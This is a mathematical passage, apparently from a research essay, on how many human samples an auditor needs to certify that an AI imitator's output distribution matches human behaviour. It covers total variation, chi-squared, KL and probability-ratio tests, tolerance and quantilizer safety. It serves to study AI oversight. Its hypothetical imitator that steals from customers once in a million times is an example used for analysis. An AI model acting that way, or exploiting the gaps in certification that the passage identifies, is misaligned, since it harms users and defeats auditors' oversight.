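The TV distance is 0.5. An auditor who could read M's probabilities would reject after a few human samples, because half of the codes that people choose have probability zero under M. An auditor who has only samples can't tell a light code from a heavy one when each has appeared once. In a set of 1,000 samples, any particular heavy code appears 0.05 times on average, so nearly every code in the set, heavy or light, appears only once.

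The evidence has to come from repeats between the two sets. Heavy codes produce these repeats whether or not M = H, but light codes produce them only if M = H. With 1,000 samples from each source, the heavy codes make about 25 repeats, give or take 5, and the light codes would add 1 if M = H. With 5,000 samples, the heavy codes make about 625, give or take 28, and the light codes would add 25. The light codes' contribution becomes comparable to chance variation only at 5,000 samples, which is half of n^(2/3).

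A rough calculation explains the exponent for any ε. Suppose B heavy outcomes share most of the probability, and the two distributions differ on about n light outcomes with total probability ε. Leaving out constants, the heavy outcomes produce N²/B repeats, with random variation of N/√B, and the light outcomes add N²ε²/n. The variation is larger when B is small, but once N is well above B, each heavy outcome occurs several times and the auditor can recognise it. The worst case is therefore when B is about N, which makes the variation about √N. Setting √N equal to N²ε²/n gives N = n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

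This argument works only when B is at most n, which requires ε to be above n^(−1/4), or about 0.03 for passcodes. For smaller ε, the pairs construction gives the higher bound, √n/ε². The sample complexity of closeness testing is the larger of the two rates, up to a constant factor.

A tester might do better than counting repeats between sets. Batu and colleagues showed that it gains nothing from the outcomes' names, because an auditor could rename all the outcomes at random before running a test and the guarantees would still hold. The only useful information is how many outcomes occur i times in one sample and j times in the other, for each i and j. Their 2000 conference paper claimed the n^(2/3) lower bound, but the proof had gaps. Paul Valiant later proved that below this rate those counts look nearly the same in both cases.

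The n^(2/3) rate assumes equal numbers of samples from H and M, although samples from M are usually much easier to get. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues work out the trade-off between the two in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020). If the auditor draws S samples from M, where S is at least N and at most n, the number of human samples needed is of order n/(ε²√S). At S = n this falls to √n/ε², the same as if M were known. For passcodes, reaching this rate takes about a million draws from M (again without constants), which any developer can generate.

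### From passcodes to sentences

The next table gives the rates at ε = 0.1, without constants. The last column is the number of samples needed to learn H outright, which Canonne gives as n/ε² and uses as the baseline for any test.

| Outcome space | M known | M and H sampled equally | Learning H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passcodes, n = 10^6 | 10^5 | 2.2 × 10^5 | 10^8 |
| 20-token replies, n = 50^20 | 10^19 | 10^24 | 10^36 |

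Testing is practical for passcodes because a company with a few million customers could supply the human samples. Knowing M's probabilities only halves the number needed.

For 20-token replies, both tests need far more samples than all usable public text could supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in June 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is enough for 1.5 × 10^13 replies of 20 tokens each. Identity testing needs about 650,000 times as many, and closeness testing about 65 billion times as many. Even the top of Epoch AI's interval is too small for identity testing by a factor of about 200,000. This comparison understates the shortfall, because the samples have to be fresh replies to the request under test, and public text is mostly about other things and has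 probably been used to train M.

People could not write enough new replies to fill the gap. If all 8 billion people alive wrote one such reply every second, they would need nearly 40 years to produce 10^19 replies and almost four million years to produce 10^24. Extra samples from M don't help much either, because the auditor must draw more than 10^24 of them before the number of human samples needed starts to fall below 10^24. Reading M's probabilities reduces the human data needed by a factor of 100,000, but the remaining 10^19 replies are still impossible to collect.

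A quantilizer also makes the passcode case difficult. With q = 0.01 and an added risk of 0.001, a TV certificate needs ε = 10^-5. At that distance, both rates for passcodes are √n/ε², which comes to 10^13 samples, or more than a thousand per living person.

All these figures are for the worst case. People's replies to many requests cluster around a few phrasings, and a test that exploits this can need far fewer samples.

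### The price of higher confidence

Lowering the error probability δ takes little extra data compared with reducing ε or increasing n. A majority vote needs 125 batches to guarantee an error probability of at most 0.1%, but Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a single test on one larger sample needs much less data.

Their test draws two sets from each source. If an outcome occurs X and X′ times in the two human sets and Y and Y′ times in M's, it contributes

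|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|.

The first two terms measure differences between the sources, and the last two measure chance differences within one source. When M = H, the contributions average zero. An outcome that occurs only once among all four sets contributes exactly zero, so this test also depends on repeated outcomes.

Its advantage is stability. Changing one sample can change the total by at most 4, whereas one more copy of a passcode that has already occurred 25,000 times would add 25,000 to a count of repeats. A standard inequality for totals of this kind shows that, except with probability δ, chance moves the total by no more than about √(N·ln(1/δ)). Canonne and Sun (2022) give a simpler proof that, when TV exceeds ε, the average total is at least of the order of the smallest of Nε, N²ε²/n and N^(3/2)ε²/√n. For the test to work, each of these must exceed the chance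 variation, which gives three conditions on N:

- N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε²;
- N ≥ n^(2/3)·ln(1/δ)^(1/3)/ε^(4/3);
- N ≥ √n·ln(1/δ)^(1/2)/ε².

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no closeness tester can improve on the largest of these by more than a constant factor. The first condition doesn't depend on n and requires about as many samples as detecting a small bias in a single coin. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that is only about 700 samples.

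When the n^(2/3) term is the largest, reducing the error probability from 1/3 to 0.1% multiplies the number of samples by about 1.8, and halving ε multiplies it by 2.5. When the √n term is the largest, as in identity testing, the same changes multiply the number of samples by 2.5 and 4, respectively.

An auditor who certifies many behaviours at once needs a small δ. To test 1,000 kinds of request with a total error of at most 1%, the auditor can set δ = 10^-5 for each. Each identity test then needs a little over three times as many samples as it would at δ = 1/3. Every kind of request also needs its own human data, which adds more to the total than the smaller δ does.

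### What the verdict means for a trained imitator

These tests guarantee acceptance only when M = H, a condition no trained imitator meets. The exception is the test by Batu and colleagues, which also accepts reliably when the distance is above zero but tiny. For passcodes tested at ε = 0.1, its guarantee extends to a TV of 0.000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than the distance the test is meant to detect. For 20-token replies, it extends to about 10^-14.

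For distances between these values and ε, the verdict depends on how the difference between M and H is distributed. Suppose M is uniform and the auditor collects 100,000 human passcodes, rejecting if there are more than 5,100 repeats. If people slightly favour one code in every pair, as in Paninski's construction, with a TV of 0.02, the expected number of repeats rises from 5,000 to 5,008, and the auditor accepts about 90% of the time. If people instead choose like M except that an extra 2% of them pick 123456, TV is again 0.02, but that code occurs about 2,000 times and produces two million repeats, so the auditor is certain to reject.

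A rejection is therefore poor evidence that M is a bad imitator, though an acceptance is evidence that the TV distance is at most ε. Even a model within 0.02 of human behaviour is not guaranteed to pass these tests, however many samples the auditor collects.

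## Allowing the imitator to be slightly wrong

An equality test doesn't guarantee developers that a good but imperfect imitator will pass, and flaws in the human data can make it reject even a perfect one. If a chatbot wrote 1% of the replies in the human sample, the auditor is drawing from a distribution that may be 0.01 away from H in total variation (TV).

A usable certificate therefore requires tolerant testing, which accepts M if its TV distance from H is at most ε₁ and rejects M if the distance is at least ε₂. (Canonne notes that statisticians call this testing with an imprecise null.) With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, one option is to learn H to within a TV distance of 0.024. The estimate is then within 0.074 of every M that the auditor must accept and at least 0.076 from every M that the auditor must reject.

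Learning takes a number of samples proportional to n, and no other method does much better. When ε₂ is a constant and ε₁ is half of it, tolerant testing needs order n/log n samples, even if the auditor knows M exactly. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) credits Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant with the proof. The natural logarithm of n is only 14 for six-digit passcodes and 78 for 20-token replies, so tolerant testing saves little over learning. Equality testing with a known M takes order √n samples.

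### How different distances produce the same counts

Let M be uniform over the million passcodes. The table compares two populations of people, giving the probability of each code in millionths, so every code has the value 1 under M.

| Population | Probabilities of the codes | TV from M |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for 125,000 codes, 1 for 750,000, 1.4 for 125,000 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.8 for 500,000 codes, 1.2 for 500,000 | 0.10 |

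The auditor must accept M as an imitator of A and reject it as an imitator of B without knowing which codes people favour, so the only useful evidence is how often codes repeat.

Write v for a code's probability in millionths. The k-th moment is the average of v^k over all the codes, and the expected number of groups of k samples that share a code is proportional to it. With 100,000 human samples, the expected numbers are:

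| Size of group, k | k-th moment, A | k-th moment, B | Matching groups, A | Matching groups, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 187 | 187 |
| 4 | 1.2464 | 1.2416 | 5.19 | 5.17 |

The equality test for passcodes, which rejects above 5,100 matching pairs, rejects M for both populations more than 90% of the time. Counting matching triples doesn't separate A from B either. The average number of matching groups of four differs by only 0.02 between A and B, while the count varies by more than 2 by chance. The auditor needs roughly a million samples to detect this difference.

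*Quantum Query Lower Bounds from Classical Moment Matching* (Kayal, Magniez and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that if the moments of two populations agree up to the (r − 1)-th, telling them apart takes order n^(1−1/r) samples. In the paper's simplest example, v is always 1 in one population and is 0 or 2 with equal probability in the other, as it is when a population uses only the even passcodes. The averages of v agree but the averages of v² are 1 and 2, so r = 2 and the bound is √n. For A and B, r = 4, and n^(3/4) is about 32,000. With far fewer samples than that, the auditor will rarely see any code four times.

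To get close to n, a proof must match many moments while keeping the distances apart. The TV from M is half the average of |v − 1|. The two distances can still differ however many moments match, because |v − 1| has a corner at v = 1 and so is not a polynomial. If it were a polynomial in v of degree r − 1, matching r − 1 moments would make the distances equal. Kayal and colleagues trace the method to Raskhodnikova, Ron, Shpilka and Smith, and its connection with polynomial approximation to Wu and Yang.

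In the proof by Canonne and colleagues, the number of times a single outcome appears has nearly the same distribution under both populations, with a TV of at most 1/(20n). The TV for all n outcomes together is then at most 1/20, which is too small for a reliable test. The TV for one outcome falls exponentially with the number of matched moments, so matching order log n of them is enough. But each extra matched moment brings the populations' distances from M closer together, and the best balance between these two effects gives the lower bound.

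### The price of tolerance

Before this work, theorists knew the cost only for ε₁ near zero and for ε₁ close to ε₂. Canonne and colleagues found it for everything in between, up to a factor of log n. When the auditor knows M, the number of human samples must be at least of order

√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

The term √n/ε₂² is the number of samples needed to test equality. The rest is the number of extra samples needed to tolerate small differences, and it disappears when ε₁ = 0. If the auditor can only sample M, the closeness-testing rate replaces √n/ε₂² and the rest stays the same.

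The next table gives the price at ε₂ = 0.1, leaving out constants. (Canonne and colleagues measure distance as twice TV, which changes only the constants.)

| ε₁ | Passcodes, n = 10^6 | 20-token replies, n = 50^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^33 |
| 0.01 | 7.2 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 0.001 | 7.2 × 10^3 | 1.2 × 10^31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of extra samples needed to allow for a slightly wrong imitator falls with the square of ε₁ while ε₁ is above ε₂² (0.01 here), and in proportion to ε₁ below that.

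Populations A and B help explain why the number of extra samples needed to tolerate a slightly wrong imitator depends on ε₁/ε₂² instead of the more obvious ε₁/ε₂. In B every code's v differs from 1 by 2ε₂ = 0.2, so the average squared deviation is 0.04. In A the average deviation is only 2ε₁ = 0.1. For A to have the same average squared deviation, some of its codes must deviate by at least b = 2ε₂²/ε₁ = 0.4. A smaller ε₁ makes b larger, which makes the unusual codes easier for the auditor to spot.

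If b is below 1, the count of a code with an unusual probability differs from the expected N/n by about bN/n, while chance moves the count by about √(N/n). The code stands out once N exceeds n/b², which is of order n(ε₁/ε₂²)². If b is well above 1, the code stands out after it has appeared a few times, which takes order n/b samples, or n·ε₁/ε₂². These are the two expressions inside the maximum, without the division by log n.

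Canonne and colleagues' test achieves these rates, also without the division by log n, as long as ε₁ is below some fixed fraction of ε₂. Like earlier tests, it adds up squared differences between counts, each divided by an estimate of its chance variation. When N exceeds n, the divisor also depends on the size of the difference, so that one badly imitated outcome cannot make a good imitator fail. The auditor doesn't have to choose ε₁ in advance, because the same test tolerates larger errors as N grows. Other methods, which use about log n moments, achieve the division by log n when ε₁ is a constant fraction of ε₂. The figure of 1.8 million passcodes is therefore correct up to constant factors for ε₁ = 0.05.

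The test can allow the imitator to be slightly wrong without needing more samples. With order √n/ε₂² samples and a known M, it reliably accepts an imitator whose TV distance from human behaviour is at most of order 1/√n or ε₂/n^(1/4), whichever is smaller. For passcodes this tolerance is about 0.001, ten times what earlier analyses guaranteed. For 20-token replies it is 10^-17, and no developer could expect to train a model that accurately.

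At ε₁ = 0.05, a tolerant passcode audit needs about 18 times as many samples as an equality test with M known. A company with several million customers might still be able to collect that many. For 20-token replies, the requirement rises from 10^19 human samples to 3 × 10^33. Reading M's probabilities no longer helps, because tolerance requires far more samples than an equality test does, whether or not M is known. Each further token with 50 options multiplies the number of samples by nearly 50, compared with about 7 for an equality test with M known.

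If replies can have any length, n is infinite and no finite sample is enough. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) proves that if the auditor assumes nothing about distributions over the integers or the real line, the worst-case error probabilities of any tolerant test add up to at least 1, which is no better than ignoring the data and tossing a coin.

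Certification also takes many samples when a quantilizer will use M. The 0.01-quantilizer with an added risk of 0.001 needed ε₂ = 10^-5. With ε₁ at half that, certification for passcodes takes 1.8 × 10^14 human samples, or more than 20,000 from every person alive.

### Cheaper kinds of closeness

The auditor could instead promise to accept only imitators that are close to H in some stricter sense than TV, while still rejecting those that are far in TV. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, worked out which promises are cheap. One candidate is the chi-squared divergence,

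χ²(H‖M) = Σ (H(x) − M(x))²/M(x).

Another is Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. A small χ²(H‖M) implies a small KL(H‖M), which implies a small Hellinger distance, which implies a small TV. A guarantee to accept imitators with a small TV therefore covers more imitators than the same guarantee for any of the other three measures. A small TV also implies a small ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The reverse bound is much weaker, because TV can be as large as √n/2 times the ℓ2 distance. If a test must reject imitators at a TV of ε, it can therefore be guaranteed to accept only those within an ℓ2 distance of order ε/√n.

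The table gives the cost of rejecting every M at a TV of ε or more, with ε held constant.

| The test must accept if | M known | M only sampled |
|---|---|---|
| M = H | √n | n^(2/3) |
| ℓ2 distance is at most about ε/√n | √n | n^(2/3) |
| χ²(H‖M) is at most ε²/4 | √n | n/log n |
| KL(H‖M) is at most ε²/4 | n/log n | n/log n |
| Hellinger distance is at most about ε/3 | n/log n | n/log n |
| TV is at most ε/2 | n/log n | n/log n |

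Chi-squared tolerance is free when the auditor knows M because a standard test already measures χ². For each outcome, the auditor takes the squared difference between its count and N·M(x), subtracts the count and divides by N·M(x). The total has an average of exactly N·χ²(H‖M). This is at most Nε²/4 for an imitator that the test must accept. For one that it must reject, χ² is at least 4ε², so the average is at least 16 times larger. When M = H, chance moves the total by order √n, so order √n/ε² samples are enough to separate the two cases. (Outcomes that M makes extremely rare would inflate the chance variation, so Daskalakis and colleagues check separately that few human samples land on them.)

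The method fails if the auditor can only sample M. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this by mixing the two sources. One mixture takes two thirds of its samples from H and one third from M, and the other reverses the shares. No outcome is more than twice as likely under one mixture as under the other, so a small Hellinger distance between the mixtures guarantees a small χ². If a test could tolerate a small χ² using few samples, running it on the mixtures would therefore give a test that tolerates a small Hellinger distance between H and M, also using few samples, which is impossible. The argument doesn't apply when M is known, because the auditor still doesn't know the probabilities of a mixture that contains H.

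KL tolerance requires many samples even when M is known. Daskalakis and colleagues found this a bit surprising, since χ² and KL are nearly proportional when all probability ratios are close to 1. The difference comes from large ratios. Suppose M is again uniform over passcodes, and people choose the same way except that 1% of their choices fall on 100 memorable codes, each about 100 times as common as M predicts. The TV is only 0.01 and KL(H‖M) is 0.036 nats, but χ²(H‖M) is 0.98. Among 10,000 human samples, the auditor should see about 99 matching pairs. A population that uses only the even codes, at a TV of 0.5 from M, would produce about 100. A test with enough KL tolerance must accept the first population and reject the second, so it needs more information than matching pairs provide. A test with chi-squared tolerance need not accept either population.

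### Whether a trained imitator would qualify

Chi-squared tolerance helps a developer only if M is likely to be chi-squared-close to H. At ε = 0.1, χ²(H‖M) must be at most 0.0025. If M produces some memorable codes 100 times less often than people do, it can meet this limit only if people choose those codes at most about once in 40,000 times.

Standard training doesn't control the χ² error well. It lowers KL(H‖M), which weights an underestimated outcome by the logarithm of H/M, whereas χ² weights it roughly by H/M itself. A model can therefore have a low loss and a very large χ². If M gives zero probability to anything that people do, however rarely, χ² is infinite. Developers often cause this by deliberately excluding the least likely tokens when they sample from a language model.

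Long outputs make the requirement even harder to meet. If the tokens in a reply were independent, 1 + χ² for the reply would be the product of the values of 1 + χ² for its tokens. A 20-token reply would then need a χ² of about 0.000125 or less per token to stay within 0.0025.

The prospects are better when H has a simple known shape. Daskalakis and colleagues describe earlier work by Acharya, Daskalakis and Kamath on testing whether probabilities fall steadily along an ordered list, or rise to a single peak and then fall. The earlier method first learns a model that is chi-squared-close if the assumed shape is correct, then tests it with order √n/ε² samples. Waiting times or amounts of money might have such a shape, but there is no obvious way to order sentences so that their probabilities do.

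Chi-squared closeness also measures error in the wrong direction for a quantilizer's safety. χ²(H‖M) is only 0.0101 for the imitator that gives 1% probability to a theft no human would commit, but it is infinite for the harmless imitator that leaves out an action people take 1% of the time.

Tolerating a small ℓ2 distance takes no extra samples with either kind of access to M, but whether an imitator qualifies depends heavily on where its errors fall. For passcodes, with ε = 0.1 and M known, the ℓ2 distance can be at most 0.0001. An M with its error spread evenly over all the codes can meet this limit with a TV of 0.05. If all the error is on one code, the TV can be no more than about 0.0001.

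### How general the gap is

Later work shows that tolerant testing takes many more samples for many properties, though the increase is limited. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) studies properties that don't depend on the names of the outcomes, such as being uniform. If an ordinary tester needs Λ samples for such a property, a tolerant one needs at most order Λ², apart from logarithmic factors. An ordinary tester rarely sees outcomes with probability far below 1/Λ² more than once, so their exact probabilities cannot decide whether the property holds. A tolerant tester can therefore concentrate on learning the more common outcomes, of which there are at most about Λ². Uniformity almost reaches this limit, since the ordinary test takes about √n samples and the tolerant one about n/log n. The paper also proves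 that tolerant testing takes nearly n samples for every property of this kind that only spread-out distributions can satisfy.

An auditor might instead settle for consistent verdicts. A replicable test usually gives the same answer when it is run twice on fresh samples with the same internal random choices, even when TV lies between zero and ε. *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024) describes such a test that needs well under n samples. A second auditor would then probably confirm the first one's verdict, but a good imitator could still fail both times.

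Tolerance can require far fewer human samples if M concentrates its probability on few outcomes. Canonne and colleagues give a version of their formula for a particular known M, which lets the auditor first discard M's rarest outcomes, up to a total probability of order ε₂. Suppose this leaves 10,000 replies that M produces about equally often. At ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, tolerance then requires between about 27,000 and 250,000 human samples, depending on the unresolved logarithm. The auditor can check how concentrated M is without collecting any human data. Chakraborty and colleagues show that concentration in H also reduces the number of samples needed. If nearly all human behaviour falls on some set of s outcomes, order s samples are enough to learn H approximately, even if the auditor doesn't know the set or its size beforehand.

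## Testing a bound on probability ratios

An auditor testing total variation (TV) can ignore M's rarest outcomes because their combined probability is too small to matter. The auditor can't ignore them when testing the ratio bound that a quantilizer's base must meet, M(E) ≤ c·H(E) for every event E, because a single outcome can violate the bound no matter how rare it is.

### One missing outcome

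Suppose M gives an outcome x probability β. If H equals M, the auditor should accept. Now suppose instead that people never do x, and H gives every other outcome 1/(1 − β) times its probability under M. The ratio M(x)/H(x) is then infinite, so the auditor should reject, although the TV between M and H is only β.

A human dataset from the world without x has the same distribution as a dataset from M that happens not to contain x. The TV between the two kinds of dataset is therefore the probability that x appears at least once in N draws from M, which is 1 − (1 − β)^N. As before, this must be at least 1/3 for any tester to succeed, so N must be at least about 0.4/β. If M produces x once in a million times, the auditor needs at least 400,000 human samples.

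When M gives every outcome a nonzero probability, the least likely outcome has a β of at most 1/n. The auditor therefore needs at least 0.4n samples, or 4 × 10^33 for 20-token replies.

β can also be far below 1/n, so no number of samples is enough for every imitator, even when n is small. If people can only comply, ask a question or refuse, and M refuses once in a trillion times, the auditor needs 400 billion samples. Language models have many such outcomes. Even if a developer removes every token with a probability below 1%, a 20-token reply can have a probability as low as 10^-40, and checking that people ever write it would take 4 × 10^39 samples. TV tests don't have this problem, because their sample complexity depends only on n and ε.

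### Collecting every outcome

The auditor usually doesn't know which outcome might be missing. Let M be uniform over the million passcodes, and suppose the auditor counts the codes that never appear in the human sample. If H = M, the expected count is n·e^(−N/n), and if people avoid one code, it is about one higher. After five million samples, about 6,700 codes are still unseen, with a standard deviation of about 80, so the auditor wouldn't notice one more.

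The auditor has to keep sampling until nearly every code has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, and it takes about n ln n draws, or 1.4 × 10^7 for passcodes. With 14.7 million samples and H = M, every code appears with probability 2/3, so an auditor who rejects whenever a code is unseen meets both conditions for a tester. With fewer than about 13.4 million samples, no rule meets both, because the number of unseen codes is the only useful evidence and varies too much by chance. For 20-token replies with M uniform, n ln n is 7 × 10^35.

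This only shows that people use every code. To establish a particular c, the auditor must also rule out codes that people use more than c times less often than M does. Such a code appears fewer than N/(cn) times on average. An ordinary code falls that low by chance with probability of about

e^(−(N/n)·(1 − (1 + ln c)/c)).

This must be below about 1/n, or some of the million ordinary codes will look suspicious. Solving for N gives the approximate figures below, which assume that H = M when the auditor should accept.

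| What the test must rule out | Multiple of n ln n | Passcodes | 20-token replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a missing outcome | 1 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^35 |
| a ratio above 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^36 |
| a ratio above 2 | 6.5 | 9 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^36 |
| a ratio above 1.1 | 235 | 3.2 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^38 |

For passcodes, a ratio test can take fewer samples than the TV test that a quantilizer would need. With q = 0.01 and an added risk of 0.001, the TV certificate took 10^13 samples, whereas 90 million are enough to show that no code is more than twice as likely under M as among people. The ratio test also tolerates an imperfect imitator better, because it examines each code separately. With about twice as many samples, it can accept every M whose ratios stay below 1.2. Both advantages depend on M being uniform over a small outcome space. For 20-token replies, ruling out a ratio above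 2 takes 5 × 10^36 samples, compared with 10^27 for the equality test at a TV of 10^-5.

### Evidence about a harmful event

Certifying the bound M(E) ≤ c·H(E) is awkward when E is harmful, because the auditor must show that people do E with probability at least M(E)/c.

Suppose M steals from customers once in a million times and the auditor wants c = 2. M then passes only if people steal at least once in two million times. If a million human samples contain no theft, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that people steal at most three times in a million, but has no evidence that they ever steal. If ten million samples contain no theft, the bound falls to three in ten million, so M fails. Certifying M at 95% confidence takes about nine thefts in nine million samples.

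If people never do E, M can pass only by giving E a probability of zero. A developer who can recognise E can filter it out, but the bound applies to every event, including those nobody has thought of.

### Proofs that no finite sample is enough

Daskalakis and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence. No finite number of samples is enough to distinguish H = M from KL(H‖M) ≥ ε², even if the auditor knows M. In their example, M always produces the same outcome, and people either always produce it too or produce a different one with probability δ. In the second case, KL(H‖M) is infinite, but the auditor needs on the order of 1/δ samples to notice the difference, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

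This KL divergence is infinite because people do something that M never does, but that omission is harmless in a quantilizer's base. The direction of the divergence also affects how many samples are needed. Daskalakis and colleagues note that when M is uniform, on the order of √n samples are enough to test KL(H‖M) for constant ε. A passcode that people never use adds only about one in a million to KL(H‖M), so the test doesn't need to detect it. The same missing passcode makes KL(M‖H) infinite, along with every Rényi divergence of M from H of order above 1. The argument with one missing outcome therefore applies to these divergences as well as to the ratio bound.

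Differential privacy also bounds a probability ratio. An algorithm that publishes statistics about a database adds random noise so that its output reveals little about any one person's record. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. The algorithm is private if no event is more than c times as likely on one database as on its neighbour. (The privacy literature writes c as e^ε.) If M and H are the output distributions on two neighbouring databases, testing this bound is the auditor's problem, except that privacy limits H/M as well as M/H.

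Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, ask whether a customer can check a company's privacy claim by running its algorithm. They prove that no finite number of runs is enough if the customer knows nothing else. Their proof uses a rare outcome whose probability is, for example, about one in a million on one database and either about the same or one in a trillion on a neighbouring database. The customer must tell these two cases apart, and the number of runs needed grows without limit as the outcome gets rarer.

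Gilbert and McMillan also consider a company that supplies a full list of its algorithm's output probabilities, which the customer doesn't trust. The customer must accept the algorithm if it is private and the list is exactly right, but may reject it simply because the list is wrong. The customer must reject it if the logarithm of the true ratio exceeds the claimed limit by more than α. If β is the smallest probability on the list, they prove that the customer needs at least order 1/(βα²) runs on each database, and that order ln n/(β²α²) are enough. With a million equally likely outcomes and α = 0.1, these expressions equal 10^8 and about 1.4 × 10^15.

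Most of this gap arises because the upper figure relies on an inequality that is loose for small probabilities. The tester counts how often each outcome occurs and compares the counts with the list. Chernoff's inequality, which is tighter for rare outcomes, reduces the number of runs to order ln n/(βα²), or 1.4 × 10^9. This is close to the figure for a ratio of 1.1 in the passcode table.

Another of their theorems shows why a better tester won't help. A privacy tester has to accept when both sets of outputs come from the same database, and reject when they come from two neighbouring databases on which the algorithm's outputs differ too much. Anyone who has the tester can therefore use it to discover which of the two databases produced some outputs, which privacy should prevent. More generally, a claim is easy to verify only if any violation of it is easy to see in the outputs. So if N human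 samples could establish a ratio bound, about N samples would have to be enough to distinguish people from any M that violates it, but they aren't enough to detect an M that steals once in a billion times.

### Allowing a small exception

Gilbert and McMillan show that testing becomes possible with the small allowance described earlier, M(E) ≤ c·H(E) + δ. Replacing either distribution with one at TV distance a raises the necessary δ by at most (1 + c)·a, so the methods for TV apply again. Let α now be the slack in δ. For a fixed c, order n/α² samples are enough when both distributions are unknown, and the number must grow almost in proportion to n. With an untrusted description, order √n/α² samples are enough.

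The difficulty is that δ must be very small. Gilbert and McMillan give 10^-8 as a typical value in privacy, which makes 1/δ² equal to 10^16. They conclude that either the customer must accept a weaker guarantee or the company must disclose more. The 0.01-quantilizer needs a δ of 10^-5. If α is set to that value, passcodes take 10^13 samples with a description and 10^16 without one.

An auditor who knows M and can accept c = 2 can use fewer samples than the general rate requires. If M(E) exceeds 2H(E) + δ for some event E, then people do E less than half as often as M does, and χ²(H‖M) is at least δ. A TV of δ guarantees only 4δ². When M is uniform, the chi-squared test therefore needs order √n/δ samples instead of √n/δ². For 20-token replies, this reduces the number from 10^27 to 10^22, which is still several hundred million times the number of replies that the usable stock of public text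 could supply. The test is also guaranteed to accept M only if χ²(H‖M) is well below 10^-5, which would be true of few trained imitators.

The exception cannot cover all of M's rare replies either. When M is spread over 50^20 replies, every reply is rare, so the exception would cover the whole distribution.

### Ranking imitators instead of certifying them

A developer might settle for knowing which of two imitators is closer to human behaviour. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) study this easier problem in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*. The evaluator knows both models' probabilities, has samples from the true distribution and computes a score for each model. The scores must rank the models correctly up to a constant factor and a small additive error, and the number of samples must not depend on the true distribution.

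They prove that no score can do this for KL(H‖M) or for any Rényi divergence of H from M of order above 1. Their proof uses two imitators that agree on one very common outcome and differ on two rare ones. Suppose one imitator gives the rare outcomes probabilities of 10^-9 and 10^-22, the other swaps these values, and H equals one of the imitators. At order 2, the divergence is zero for the matching imitator and 9.2 nats for the other. Yet a million human samples contain neither rare outcome 99.9% of the time, and the evaluator can then only guess which imitator matches H.

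The same construction works for KL, but it needs much more extreme numbers because KL gives less weight to rare events. To produce a KL divergence of 1 nat, the smaller probability would have to be about e^(−10^9). Aiyer and colleagues measure the ratio H/M, whereas a quantilizer's safety depends on M/H. But swapping the two imitators' roles gives the same divergence, so their construction also rules out ranking imitators by the divergence of M from H.

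Leaving out rare events does not always help. Chen and colleagues' coverage measure is the share of human replies that are at least b times rarer under M than under H, and it counts each such reply equally however large the ratio. Aiyer and colleagues show that such a threshold creates a different problem. Suppose b = 2 and M complies 40% of the time. If people comply 80% of the time, the ratio is exactly 2 and the measure is 0.8. If they comply 79.99% of the time, the measure is 0. Telling these cases apart takes tens of millions of samples, and a smaller difference would take even more. A ratio test avoids this problem by leaving a gap between the values of c it accepts and those it rejects. Aiyer and colleagues instead get a positive result by assuming that no ratio lies close to the threshold and that every outcome people produce has at least some minimum probability.

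They also prove that an imitator with a higher TV can have a lower average loss on human text. Suppose one imitator puts 40% of its probability on things people never do and otherwise matches them. Its TV is 0.40, and its loss is 0.51 nats above the minimum. Another imitator, with a TV of only 0.01, gives a probability of e^(−100) to an action that people take 1% of the time, which puts its loss 0.94 nats above the minimum.

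| Source | Access | Quantity | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | M known, H sampled | KL(H‖M) | no finite number (order √n if M is uniform) |
| Gilbert and McMillan | both sampled | M/H and H/M | no finite number |
| Gilbert and McMillan | both sampled, with an untrusted description | M/H and H/M | at least order 1/(βα²) |
| Gilbert and McMillan | both sampled | both ratios, with an exception δ | nearly n |
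| Gilbert and McMillan | both sampled, with an untrusted description | both ratios, with an exception δ | order √n/α² is enough |
| Aiyer and colleagues | two imitators known, H sampled | ranking by KL, Rényi divergence or coverage, all based on H/M | no finite number |

### When M is known and H is not

An auditor who can read M's probabilities but can only observe people falls between Gilbert and McMillan's two settings. They don't analyse this case, so we have to infer from their proofs how it compares with those settings.

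Their impossibility proof compares two cases that differ in only one of the two distributions, so knowing the other doesn't help an auditor tell the cases apart. If M is the distribution that stays the same, the proof shows that no fixed number of human samples is enough for every M, even when the auditor knows M.

For one particular M, the auditor can run the test with a finite number of samples by counting outcomes and comparing the counts with M's probabilities. This takes order c·ln n/(βα²) samples, where β is the smallest probability that M gives to anything it can produce. The factor c appears because some outcomes may be c times rarer among people than under M. The auditor can often work out an upper limit on β before collecting any human data, and will usually find that the test needs too many samples to be practical.

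The auditor could also treat M as an untrusted description of H. The results for a full description, which need fewer samples, then apply, but they guarantee acceptance only if H equals M exactly. For an imperfect imitator, allowing an exception δ doesn't avoid the extra samples that tolerance requires. With c = 1, the condition M(E) ≤ H(E) + δ means that TV is at most δ, and tolerant testing in TV takes order n/log n samples even when M is known. Larger c probably requires a similar number, because the smallest δ that works is then a sum of terms max(0, M(x) − c·H(x)), which have the same kind of sharp corner that makes tolerant testing in TV require so many samples.

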